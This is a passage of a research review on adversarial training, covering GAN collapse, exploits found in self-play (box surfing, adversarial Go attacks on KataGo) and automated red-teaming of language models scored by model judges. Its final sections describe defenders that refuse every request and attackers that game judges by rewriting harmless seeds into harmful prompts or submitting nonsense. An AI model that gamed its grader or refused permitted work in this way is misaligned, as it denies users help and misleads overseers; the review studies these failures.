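The optimal discriminator, D*, gives 0.75 to an image that is three times as common in the data as among the generator's samples. If the generator matches the data exactly, D* gives every image 0.5, and the generator cannot improve its score any further.

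Early in training, real and generated images barely overlap. The optimal discriminator then outputs nearly 1 on every real image and nearly 0 on every fake, and small changes to the fakes barely affect its output, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. Suppose the discriminator converts a score s to a probability D = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, so a fake with D = 0.001 gives the generator a gradient of size 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested having the generator maximise log D instead, which has a slope of 1 − D, or 0.999 for the same fake. Both objectives reward the generator for raising D on its fakes, although the game with the new objective is no longer constant-sum. The change can't help if s itself is flat around the sample.

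Mode collapse is the opposite failure, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output, which the current discriminator accepts as real. Suppose the data are half cats and half dogs, and the discriminator rates one cat picture slightly above everything else. The generator does best by producing that picture for every noise input. The discriminator then learns to reject it, the generator switches to a dog, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Each picture may be convincing, but the generator hasn't learned the distribution. Attackers in automated red-teaming can similarly settle on one kind of attack.

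In the GAN objective, the generator moves first and the discriminator responds, so a generator that made only cats would face a discriminator that had adapted to it. If the discriminator moved first, the generator could concentrate all its output where the discriminator was weakest. Actual training alternates small updates to the two networks, so neither fully adapts to the other.

### Discriminator collapse in a two-Gaussian model

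*On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2018) uses a small model to show what goes wrong when the discriminator's replies are incomplete. The real data come from two bell curves of equal weight and unit variance, and the generator has to learn their centres. The discriminator consists of two intervals on the number line, and it labels points inside them as real and points outside as generated. Its score is the share of real data inside the intervals minus the share of generated data inside them, plus a constant.

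In one of their examples, the real centres are at −2 and 2, the generator's are at −1 and 2.5, and one of the discriminator's intervals runs from −1 to 0.2. At the left end of that interval, the generator's density is about 0.20 and the real density 0.12. At the right end, they are about 0.11 and 0.06. Fakes are denser than real points throughout the interval.

Gradient steps move each end of the interval in the direction that raises the score. Here, excluding points raises the score, so the left end moves right and the right end moves left until the interval has no width. A much better position exists to the left of about −1.5, where real points outnumber generated ones. But to get there, the left end would have to cross the stretch from −1 to −1.5, and each step across it would lower the score.

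Li and colleagues call this discriminator collapse. An interval of zero width contains no points, so it contributes nothing to the generator's gradient, and they report that it never reopens. The reason is clearest when both have collapsed. The generator then gets no gradient and stops moving, so the densities that closed the intervals don't change.

An optimal discriminator avoids this by moving directly to the best intervals after every generator step. Li and colleagues prove that the generator then gets as close to the real distribution as desired, provided that its steps are small and neither the real centres nor its own starting centres are too close together. They ran simulations from a grid of starting positions, with 120 random choices of intervals for each. The optimal discriminator succeeded except where the generator's two centres began at the same point. Ordinary gradient training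 often failed. "Unrolled" training, in which each generator update accounts for five future discriminator steps, failed less often than ordinary training but more often than the optimal discriminator.

Li and colleagues held the generator still and let the discriminator take many steps, but the discriminator's interval still collapsed. This complicates the idea that the faster learner wins, because additional steps help only if they move the learner toward a better solution.

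Unlike the model's discriminator, a neural network has no intervals to close, and whether large discriminators collapse in a comparable way is an open question. The model's two bell curves also overlap everywhere, which makes an optimal discriminator look safer than it would be with images. Where real and generated images don't overlap, the optimal discriminator leaves the generator without a gradient.

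### Changing the learning rates before BigGAN collapses

The best evidence on learning speed in a large GAN comes from *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018). Their system, BigGAN, set records on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but its training eventually collapsed, with image quality falling from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations. The researchers resumed training from copies of the networks saved 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse, with one thing changed.

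| Change before the collapse | What happened |
|---|---|
| Raise either network's learning rate, or both | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the generator's rate only | Collapse delayed, sometimes by over 100,000 iterations, but quality stalled or slowly declined |
| Lower the discriminator's rate only | Immediate collapse |
| More discriminator steps per generator step | No effect, or a delay with the same loss of progress |
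| Freeze the generator | Discriminator stayed stable and its loss drifted towards zero |
| Freeze the discriminator | Generator collapsed at once and the discriminator's loss rose above 300 |

That loss normally ranged from 0 to 3. BigGAN's discriminator gives each image an unbounded score, and its loss on a generated image is 1 plus that score whenever the score is above −1. A loss above 300 therefore means that generated images were scoring around 300, although a real image incurs no loss once it scores above 1. This is a clear case of referee exploitation, because the generator's images scored far higher with the frozen discriminator than real photographs needed to, while their actual quality collapsed.

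Slowing the discriminator caused a collapse and slowing the generator postponed one, as we should expect if the faster learner exploits the other player. But then raising the discriminator's learning rate should have helped, and instead it caused an immediate collapse, possibly because a higher rate makes each step larger and more erratic without necessarily bringing the network closer to its best reply. Taking more discriminator steps is a better test of speed, and it didn't prevent collapse either.

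Brock and colleagues conclude that the discriminator has to stay close to optimal, and that favouring it over the generator isn't enough for stability. They suggest that an optimal discriminator may be necessary but not sufficient, or that something in training stops it from becoming optimal. The two-Gaussian model is an example of the second possibility. So relative speed matters a great deal when the referee falls behind, but it doesn't explain every collapse.

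### Adversarial directions and memorised photographs

A generator learns by following the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel so that the discriminator rates the image as more real. Attacks on image classifiers use the same kind of gradient to find changes that flip the classifier's label but are too small for a person to notice. The altered images are called adversarial examples. So a generator could be learning, in part, to change the discriminator's classification without making the image more realistic.

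Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. During training, they measured how often a generated image that the discriminator labelled fake had a near-identical neighbour that the generator could also produce but the discriminator labelled real. The share of such images was large and fluctuated in several kinds of GAN. They also attacked two trained discriminators directly, and the attacks took fewer than four steps on average.

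Their remedy, direct adversarial training, changes only the images the discriminator trains on. Before each update, the algorithm nudges every real image in the direction that would make the discriminator score it like a typical fake, and nudges every fake the other way. The discriminator then trains on the altered images with their original labels. In the three more developed GANs they tested, this improved the FID on all five datasets, but the gains varied. One system went from 23.54 to 20.43 on bedroom photographs, while another went only from 17.71 to 17.69 on CIFAR-10.

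This fits the adversarial-direction account, but the gains have another possible explanation. To a first approximation, nudging a correctly classified real image subtracts a multiple of ‖∇D(x)‖² from the discriminator's objective, where ∇D(x) measures how steeply its output changes as the pixels change. This is a gradient penalty, which stabilises GANs for reasons that needn't involve adversarial examples. When the discriminator has misclassified an image, the sign reverses and the method rewards steepness, which helps the network correct its mistake. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with one common loss, direct adversarial training reached an FID of 24.38 and an older gradient penalty reached 24.40. With the original GAN loss, the gap was wider, at 26.98 against 27.80. Generators probably do exploit adversarial directions, but these results don't establish how much of the instability comes from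 them.

A discriminator can also do too well by memorising the training set. Brock and colleagues tested BigGAN's discriminators before training collapsed and found that the networks classified more than 98% of the training photographs correctly, but only 50% to 55% of photographs held back from training. As a referee, such a network would reject about half of the genuine photographs it hadn't seen before.

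A discriminator comes closest to exploitation when it memorises the real images in its training set. Its labels are correct, so it isn't exploiting an error, but it gets its reward by recognising particular files instead of learning what real photographs look like. The danger is greatest with small datasets, which are easier to memorise. A discriminator that knows every real image can confidently reject everything the generator produces, however good it is, which again leaves the generator without a useful gradient.

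Brock and colleagues are less concerned about memorisation. They argue that the discriminator's job is to distil the training data into a useful signal, and BigGAN produced excellent images with discriminators that had memorised ImageNet. But they also suspect that memorisation causes sudden jumps in the discriminator's weights. Once the discriminator is confidently right about every real image, it learns only from fakes and may drift towards calling everything fake, until it misjudges many real images at once and its weights jump. Training on 292 million photographs, about two orders of magnitude more than ImageNet, stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations. This is consistent with their suspicion, although the larger collection also differed in other ways. Two other results count against it. A smaller discriminator and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, should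 both have reduced memorisation, but both made training worse.

### What the balancing interventions change

Most remedies for GAN instability restrict the discriminator, change its input, or alter the pace of training. Minibatch discrimination, an older one, addresses mode collapse by letting the discriminator evaluate samples as a group. A generator that makes only cats may fool a discriminator that examines each image alone, but a batch of 64 cats is easy to identify as fake. A simpler version gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in the batch vary.

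The simpler version can help only slightly. Researchers often test for mode collapse with Stacked MNIST, in which each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the variation measure raised the number of combinations a GAN produced from 857 to 881.

Huang and colleagues raise coverage from 693 of the 1,000 combinations to all of them by replacing the standard loss with a paired one, while keeping the same small networks and penalties. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, had proposed scoring generated images relative to real ones. Huang and colleagues use a version that pairs each fake with a real image, and the generator's loss depends on the difference between the two scores. They argue that if one boundary separates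 all the real images from all the fakes, a generator can succeed by pushing every sample just past it at the same place. Comparing fakes with individual real images in effect creates a boundary near each real image, so the generator can't succeed by crossing at a single place.

Gradient penalties make the discriminator less steep. The two that matter most today are

R<sub>1</sub> = (γ/2) E<sub>real</sub>‖∇D(x)‖² and R<sub>2</sub> = (γ/2) E<sub>fake</sub>‖∇D(x)‖²

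where γ sets the strength. If the generator already matches the data, any remaining slope in the discriminator pushes it away from the right answer. These penalties flatten that slope. An earlier penalty pulled the steepness towards one instead of zero, so it kept pushing even when the generator had finished.

Stability of this kind can make the generated images worse. In BigGAN, an R<sub>1</sub> penalty at the recommended strength prevented collapse but cut the Inception Score by 45%. This score is higher when a classifier can label the images confidently and the images cover many classes. The weakest penalty that still prevented sudden collapse lowered the score by 20%. Brock and colleagues got better results by constraining the discriminator less, letting training eventually collapse, and keeping a copy of the model from just before the collapse.

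R<sub>1</sub> is not always enough either. In Huang and colleagues' Stacked MNIST experiment, training diverged quickly with R<sub>1</sub> alone, whichever loss they used, and became stable when they added R<sub>2</sub>. Their proof that either penalty is enough for their paired loss applies only when both networks start close to the solution. Early in training the networks are far from it, and R<sub>1</sub>, which is applied only to real images, does little to control how the discriminator behaves on fakes.

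Spectral normalisation limits steepness through the weights instead. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. The output of the whole network then can't change much faster than its input. BigGAN used this in both networks and still collapsed. The generator's largest singular values grew and then exploded at collapse. Brock and colleagues managed to limit these values, but training still collapsed, so the explosion was probably a symptom.

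Giving the two players separate learning rates is the most direct test of the speed explanation, and the results are mixed. In the main BigGAN experiments, the discriminator had four times the generator's learning rate and took two steps for each generator step, the best of the ratios from one to six that the researchers tried. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, found separate rates ineffective in their transformer-based system. The absolute rate can matter as much as the ratio. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, showed that wider networks change their outputs more at each step, so the researchers lowered the learning rate in proportion to the width. When they gave a mid-sized model the rate meant for a smaller one, training diverged. *FAIL* (2026), a method for training image generators, instead freezes the generator for the initial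 steps so that the discriminator can learn something useful first.

Data augmentation is the usual answer to memorisation. The algorithm shifts, rotates or otherwise alters images before passing them to the discriminator, which therefore rarely receives the same image twice. This also makes real and generated images overlap more, which gives the generator a better gradient. However, Lin and colleagues suspect that the choice of alterations teaches the discriminator which departures from the data to tolerate. For some runs, they preferred a cruder method, replacing the discriminator with an older copy of itself when training stalled. This worked surprisingly well, which suggests that the current discriminator had become too good for the generator to learn from.

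So the right intervention depends on which network is ahead, and a designer who knows only that training has failed can't tell whether to strengthen the discriminator or weaken it. BigGAN's generator became unstable when its discriminator was frozen, while the generator in *Adversarial Flow Models* started learning again when its discriminator was rolled back to an earlier state.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

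Huang and colleagues' baseline, R3GAN, combines the paired loss with both gradient penalties and discards most of the older tricks. They started from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN for faces, which had an FID of 7.52 in their short training runs. Removing its special features raised the FID to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and modern network designs then lowered it to 7.05. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Most of the improvement in image quality therefore came from better networks, which the stable loss made usable. Later work builds on R3GAN, including *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), which uses it to generate images of embryos.

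Hyun and colleagues extended the same kind of loss to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet. Enlarging either network alone helped, but enlarging the discriminator helped considerably more. The generator also improved when they trained the discriminator to imitate the features of a separate vision model, even though the generator's own training task stayed the same. Both results suggest that, in a stably trained GAN, improving the discriminator, which acts as the referee, also improves the generator.

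The evaluation by Hyun and colleagues also shows that a discriminator can improve the outside measure, FID, more than it improves the pictures when both rely on similar networks. The older StyleGAN-XL uses a discriminator built on a network trained to classify ImageNet, and FID relies on a similar classifier. StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 2.30, better than the 2.96 of their partly trained model. When they recalculated the distance using features from CLIP, a different vision model, the order reversed, with StyleGAN-XL at 2.62 and their own model at 2.21.

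Some of the instability isn't caused by exploiting a referee. *Adversarial Flow Models* points out that the GAN objective determines which images the generator should produce but not which noise should become which image, so the generator drifts among countless equally good assignments. The researchers added a term to the generator's loss that keeps each output close to its input noise, and faded it out during training. Their standard transformers diverged without this term at every penalty strength they tried, with FIDs above 170. Adding it brought the FID down to about 54 at the best setting in the same short test, and full training of their largest standard model reached 2.38. The method doesn't solve vanishing gradients, for which it still relies on augmentation and older discriminators.

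Developers now often use adversarial training to finish a model already trained by other means. Diffusion models generate an image slowly, by removing noise over many steps, and adversarial training can teach them to do it in one step. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several recent methods of this kind for video. One of them, *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025), starts with a video diffusion model of 8 billion parameters and trains it against a discriminator of the same size.

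The earlier failure reappeared at this scale. Without a gradient penalty, the discriminator's loss fell rapidly to zero and the generator produced images of solid colour. An exact R<sub>1</sub> penalty was impractical in a network that large, so the researchers approximated it by adding slight noise to real samples and penalising any change in the discriminator's output. This kept training stable for a time, and they stopped the image stage after 350 generator updates, before quality began to decline.

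Human raters then compared the one-step model with the original model running for 25 steps. For images, the one-step model led by 37 percentage points on visual fidelity, which covered detail, colour and realism, but trailed by 13 on whether objects and bodies had the right structure. For video, it led by 10 points on fidelity and trailed by 39 on structure. A generator that had learned to exploit its discriminator by making surfaces look good would show this pattern. Lin, Xia and colleagues mainly attribute the structural errors to the generator's limited capacity, since it has to do in one pass what the original did in 25. Both explanations may be partly right, because structure also improved when the discriminator used features from several of its layers.

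A final stage of adversarial training can also help models that still generate images in many steps. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, replaced the fixed error measure of an existing image model with a learned discriminator and continued training. The FID fell from 8.26 to 3.63 without guidance, a technique that steers samples towards the requested class, and from 2.06 to 1.53 with it. GANs are workable again, but they aren't the only way to generate images quickly. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports a single-step FID of 1.29 on the same benchmark, ahead of both transformer GANs described above.

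### From discriminators to separate referees

The frozen discriminator in BigGAN is the closest GAN equivalent of a frozen judge in debate, and the generator exploited it almost immediately. A language-model debater should find its judge harder to exploit, if only because it usually receives just a verdict on a whole answer and has to find a trick by chance before training can reinforce it. The generator receives an exact gradient through the discriminator, which indicates how to change every pixel. The BigGAN result is good evidence that a fixed referee can fail badly when a player is optimised against it, but weak evidence of how long a fixed language-model judge would last.

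The usual remedy in GANs is to keep training the referee, but this is harder to do elsewhere. A GAN's discriminator always has correct labels to train on, whereas anyone who updates a judge while training a language model needs another source of correct verdicts.

GANs are least informative about the critic's side of debate. A critic is rewarded when the judge rejects a correct answer, but a discriminator that rejects a generated image is always right about where the image came from. If it rejects generated images too confidently, the generator loses its gradient and learning stalls, but no third player is rewarded for this. GAN experiments therefore can't show whether a critic would learn to exploit a judge before a proposer did.

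The GAN experiments also can't separate two of the proposed explanations. Slowing BigGAN's discriminator slowed the generator's opponent but also weakened its referee, so the collapse that followed could support either the explanation based on learning speed or the one based on the kind of referee.

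## Audits of self-play agents under fixed rules

In self-play under fixed rules, the opponent and the referee are separate, whereas a GAN's discriminator acts as both. A recording of a self-play game therefore usually shows whether the winner exploited the opponent or the referee. Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers either watch agents during training or train a new agent to beat a finished one.

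### The order of discoveries in hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues counted six strategies in hide-and-seek, most of them a reply to the one before.

| Strategy | Team | Episodes before it appeared | Relies on a simulator flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Start of training | No |
| Building shelters from boxes | Hiders | 25 million | No |
| Climbing in with a ramp | Seekers | 100 million | No |
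| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | 110 million | No |
| Riding on a box ("box surfing") | Seekers | 380 million | Yes |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still | No |

The researchers expected the fourth strategy to be the last, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. About 270 million episodes later, the seekers got around that strategy by dragging a box to the edge of the play area, climbing onto it from a locked ramp, and riding it to the shelter.

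The hiders learned to block box surfing by locking all the boxes, but the physics that made it possible stayed the same. This defense was only partly successful. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box.

Box surfing was the only one of the six strategies that depended on a flaw, but both teams exploited the simulator in other ways. The technology site Packt Hub lists several examples. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air. Hiders used faulty contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and a few learned to grab a box and run away with it endlessly. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* notes that agents quite often find some unintended way to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

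The designers changed the referee to stop agents from running away, but not to stop box surfing. The 10-point penalty for straying too far makes running away a losing strategy. In a simpler version of the game, the penalty also applied to taking objects outside.

A variant of the game shows that such a penalty can achieve little when it misses the source of the problem. Baker and colleagues scattered food around the middle of the arena and rewarded seekers for collecting it and hiders for protecting it. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when seekers can't move, to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This protected the food, so the referee made an error only if the task was to build something rather than to guard the food.

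The researchers also varied a penalty for hiders that went too near the outer walls. Removing the penalty halved the training needed to learn the trap, and applying it throughout the episode doubled the training needed. In the last version, the hiders stayed away from the walls and pushed the seekers with a long box. The seekers were trapped every time because the penalty did not change the rule that left them helpless for half the episode.

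### An attack on how the game ends

Wang and colleagues trained their Go adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries couldn't read KataGo's weights, but they could query its network to predict its next move, and they learned only from their own moves. KataGo gets stronger the more positions it examines before moving, and each position examined counts as a visit.

The first attack to emerge tricked KataGo into passing too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, when KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary secured one corner, scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger area to lower its score, and passed as soon as KataGo did. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

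Some observers suspected that KataGo was being polite, as a human player might be when a game is obviously over. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because they had switched off KataGo's optional features for playing in a human style. The network also receives the rules in force as an input, and close variants of these rules were the most common in its training. KataGo therefore misplayed the game it had learned, although the attack works only because of how the rules end and score the game.

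The researchers changed the player rather than the scoring rule, forbidding KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside territory that was already completely safe. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and the restricted KataGo was about as strong as before.

### An attack on KataGo's judgement

Repeating the attack against the version of KataGo with restricted passing produced the adversary that captures a ring of stones. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Its win rate was similar (97.3%) without the passing restriction, so it wasn't exploiting a quirk of the patch. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take a good home computer over an hour.

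KataGo's search relies on a value network that estimates who is winning. In the games KataGo lost, the network typically gave it a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. The referee scored these games correctly despite the network's error. The attack would become referee exploitation if the network's estimate decided the reward, as a model's own judgement does in some forms of self-play.

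The trick is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo 2–1 that July. But Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

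Such weaknesses seem to persist. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people can now beat the top Go programs by playing deliberately chaotic, foolish-looking moves, a method first found by pitting weak programs against strong ones.

### Failed defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked well against the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues resumed the adversary's training against the new KataGo, it learned a slightly different way to capture a ring.

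Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. They first alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the convolutional networks that other Go programs use, which process a board in small patches.

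| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 network | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
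| Same network | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 65,536 | 78% |

These win rates aren't directly comparable, because more search makes KataGo harder to beat. The modified ring that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' site of game records. The newly trained attacker in the sixth row won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo harder to exploit but not safe, and the new attacker had used less than 5% of the computation spent on KataGo.

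In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then forbids the recapture it needs. One of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, and the adversary wins as a result. The error is KataGo's, because this rule is working as intended and KataGo receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

The transformer result counts against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of convolutional and transformer networks. Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid is more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only opponents that match its strength and reason the same way gains little from exploring strange positions, and can learn a method of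 judging groups that fails badly on rings.

### Attackers in unfair games

Go is constant-sum, but many video games aren't. In those games, both players may lose points for a draw or earn points for collecting resources. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the method of *Adversarial Policies* (2019), an earlier attack on simulated robots, works less well in such games because an attacker can earn a high reward without reducing its opponent's.

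They instead train the attacker to maximise its own expected reward minus the victim's. Suppose that building up an economy gives the attacker 10 points and leaves the victim's score unchanged, while a raid gives the attacker 6 and lowers the victim's score by 8. An attacker trained only on its own reward would choose the economy, but under the new objective it would choose the raid, which is worth 14 points to the economy's 10. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and fight, this attacker won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the older method.

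Guo and colleagues also found that their agents could win by abusing a game's unfairness, even when they had very little influence on the victim's decisions. Such agents can't be winning mainly by luring the victim into mistakes. If the game is meant to reward skill, these wins are closer to exploiting the referee. Retraining the victims against these agents made the victims more resistant, but it didn't make the rules fairer.

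### Past opponents, leagues and patched rules

The simplest balancing intervention is to train a player against old copies of itself as well as its latest version. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, it might learn paper to beat rock, scissors to beat paper, and then rock again, beating its predecessor each time. Against an equal mixture of all three, no single choice has an advantage, so the agent is no longer rewarded for switching.

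Past versions of a player tend to share its blind spots. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) proposes training against a varied population to defend against adversarial policies. This takes more compute, and *DiffFP* (2025) notes that the benefits shrink as the population grows. With limited compute, many members of the population also end up poorly trained.

AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's StarCraft II program, used a league of agents with specialised roles. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) explains that the main agents trained against themselves and frozen copies of every past player. "Main exploiters" trained only against the main agents, and "league exploiters" trained against all past players. When an exploiter added a frozen copy of itself to the league, the developers could reset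 the exploiter to its starting point, a model trained by supervised learning, so that it could look for a different weakness instead of refining the last one.

AlphaStar's main exploiters do much the same job as the adversaries that beat KataGo, except that AlphaStar's main agents kept training and could learn from losing to them. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of officially ranked human players. That ranking measures strength against people playing normally, and KataGo also did very well on that measure.

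A better test is to train a new exploiter against the agent after the agent's own training ends. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test in the fighting game Street Fighter. For every two-player training method tested, the exploiter learned to beat the best agent more than half the time. Competition had helped, since most of those agents were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but none was close to unexploitable.

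These methods remain in use. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker agent, trains against a league of its own past versions and deliberately bad players written by hand. KataGo's losses to an adversary that amateurs can beat are a good reason to include the bad players. In red-teaming, *GPT-Red* (2026) used a single defender only in preliminary experiments.

Training with past opponents, populations and leagues addresses exploitation of the opponent but doesn't correct the referee. The same is true of the extra training positions and the ban on early passing in Go, which change how KataGo plays but not how the game is scored. In a hide-and-seek league, an exploiter would earn as much by box surfing as by seeking well, and more exploiters would probably find the flaw sooner. The other players might learn to block box surfing, as the hiders did, or copy it.

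Designers can fix the referee by changing the rules or the simulator, as they did by penalizing agents for leaving the arena. Stopping agents from pushing themselves along in mid-air would have removed box surfing, and a scoring rule that discounted dead stones would have kept KataGo's opponent from benefiting when KataGo passed early. But designers can patch only the flaws they know about, and the hide-and-seek team had thought the game was finished 270 million episodes before box surfing appeared. A league could help find such flaws if somebody watches the recordings.

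### What audits can and cannot explain

An audit can establish that an exploit exists and how often it works, but it rarely explains why one side found it first. In the Go experiments, the researchers froze KataGo and assigned the other player to exploit it, so KataGo's defeat doesn't show which player would have become the exploiter if both had been learning. Scores can't show this either, because one side's gain may only reflect the other's weakness, as Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*.

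A failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the adversaries did fairly badly against the version of KataGo they were trained to beat. The final adversary beat all of those versions, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

Hide-and-seek, where both teams were learning, offers some support for the payoff explanation. A win is worth the same to either team, but after the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers had little left to gain from ordinary seeking and more to gain from an exploit. This account is post hoc, however, and nobody has tested it by leaving the seekers another way to reach the hiders. The StarCraft experiment did deliberately change an attacker's payoffs, which had a large effect on how well it exploited the game, but the researchers had already chosen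 which player would be the attacker.

The evidence on turn order is mixed. Box surfing fits the idea that the last mover benefits, since the seekers act after the hiders have built their shelter. In the food game, the hiders benefited from moving first, while the seekers couldn't respond. Playing unopposed for a time may matter more than moving last. Something similar happened between training runs in Go, where the side that had trained most recently usually won.

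There is clearer evidence that an adversary's information about its opponent affects how often it wins. The attack that tricks KataGo into passing won 15% of games against KataGo with eight visits when the adversary predicted KataGo's moves without accounting for search. With no change to either player's training, it won 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly.

Differences in learning speed or capacity don't explain hide-and-seek well, because one set of weights controlled both teams. With separate weights, the agents still reached all six strategies, but more slowly. In Go, the adversaries needed a fraction of KataGo's training and were much worse at the game. But they learned while KataGo did not, so a difference in learning speed could still explain their wins. Letting KataGo search more reduced the adversary's wins but did not eliminate them, even at 10 million visits.

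The referee explanation works best for identifying which side could exploit a given flaw. Box surfing helps a team that has to reach a shelter, and running off with a box helps a team that has to stay out of sight. Go's scoring is exact, so the ring attack had to exploit KataGo's mistakes. But agents may not learn to exploit a flaw in the referee. When Baker and colleagues trained agents in arenas without the randomly placed walls, the agents developed at most four strategies, and the seekers never learned to surf.

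## Automated red-teaming runs scored by language-model judges

Automated red-teaming has no set of rules that can determine whether a reply is harmful, so its referees are mostly language models that grade text. Their errors are harder to predict than those of a scoring rule, and both players keep learning while the judge makes these errors. The attacker is supposed to find harmful requests that the defender will answer and, in some systems, harmless requests that it will refuse.

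### How each side can win without doing its job

The attacker can cheat by changing the task. If it receives a harmless seed request and writes a harmful prompt instead, a judge that reads only the new prompt and the reply will reward it for any harmful answer. It can also submit a meaningless prompt, and is rewarded if the judge scores the confused reply as a failure. The defender can refuse every request, which is safe but makes the model useless.

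The rewards in Self-RedTeam, built by Liu and colleagues, show how much a player can gain from these shortcuts. The sizes of the rewards for harmlessness and correct refusal are both adjustable. The table sets each at 1 point and leaves out the extra terms for formatting and for keeping the seed's intent.

| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Vague but harmless | 0 | 0 |
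| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Vague but harmless | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Let h be the probability that a prompt is harmful, given what the defender can tell from reading it. Refusing earns 2h points on average, and answering whatever the prompt asks earns −2h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 4h. A vague reply that the classifiers label neither harmful nor a refusal earns 2 − 2h, which is never less than answering earns. If half the prompts are harmful and the defender can't tell which, h is one half, so refusing everything earns an average of 1 point per prompt and answering everything earns 0.

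Training on the game's reward alone made replies worse. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4o, the win rate of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 14B fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. It fell almost as far, to 22.5%, when the defender trained on fixed prompts with no attacker, so the reward probably caused more of the drop than the competition did. Mixing ordinary examples written by the original model into the training raised the rate to 38.1%.

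The attacker's incentives are also lopsided. Its reward is at most 0 when the defender refuses a harmless prompt, but 2 when the defender gives a harmful answer to a harmful prompt, so it has a reason to turn harmless seeds into harmful prompts. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker's success rate stayed high, but only about 60% of its rewrites kept the seed's intent.

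### The dispute over zero-sum payoffs

In Self-RedTeam and the system described in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, a single network plays both attacker and defender, and in the core game one player's gain is the other's loss. These opposed rewards prevent the degenerate case that *Be Your Own Red Teamer* set out to avoid, in which both players benefit from the same judge error. They do not stop the defender from refusing everything, which would earn it the maximum reward of 1 while the attacker earned 0.

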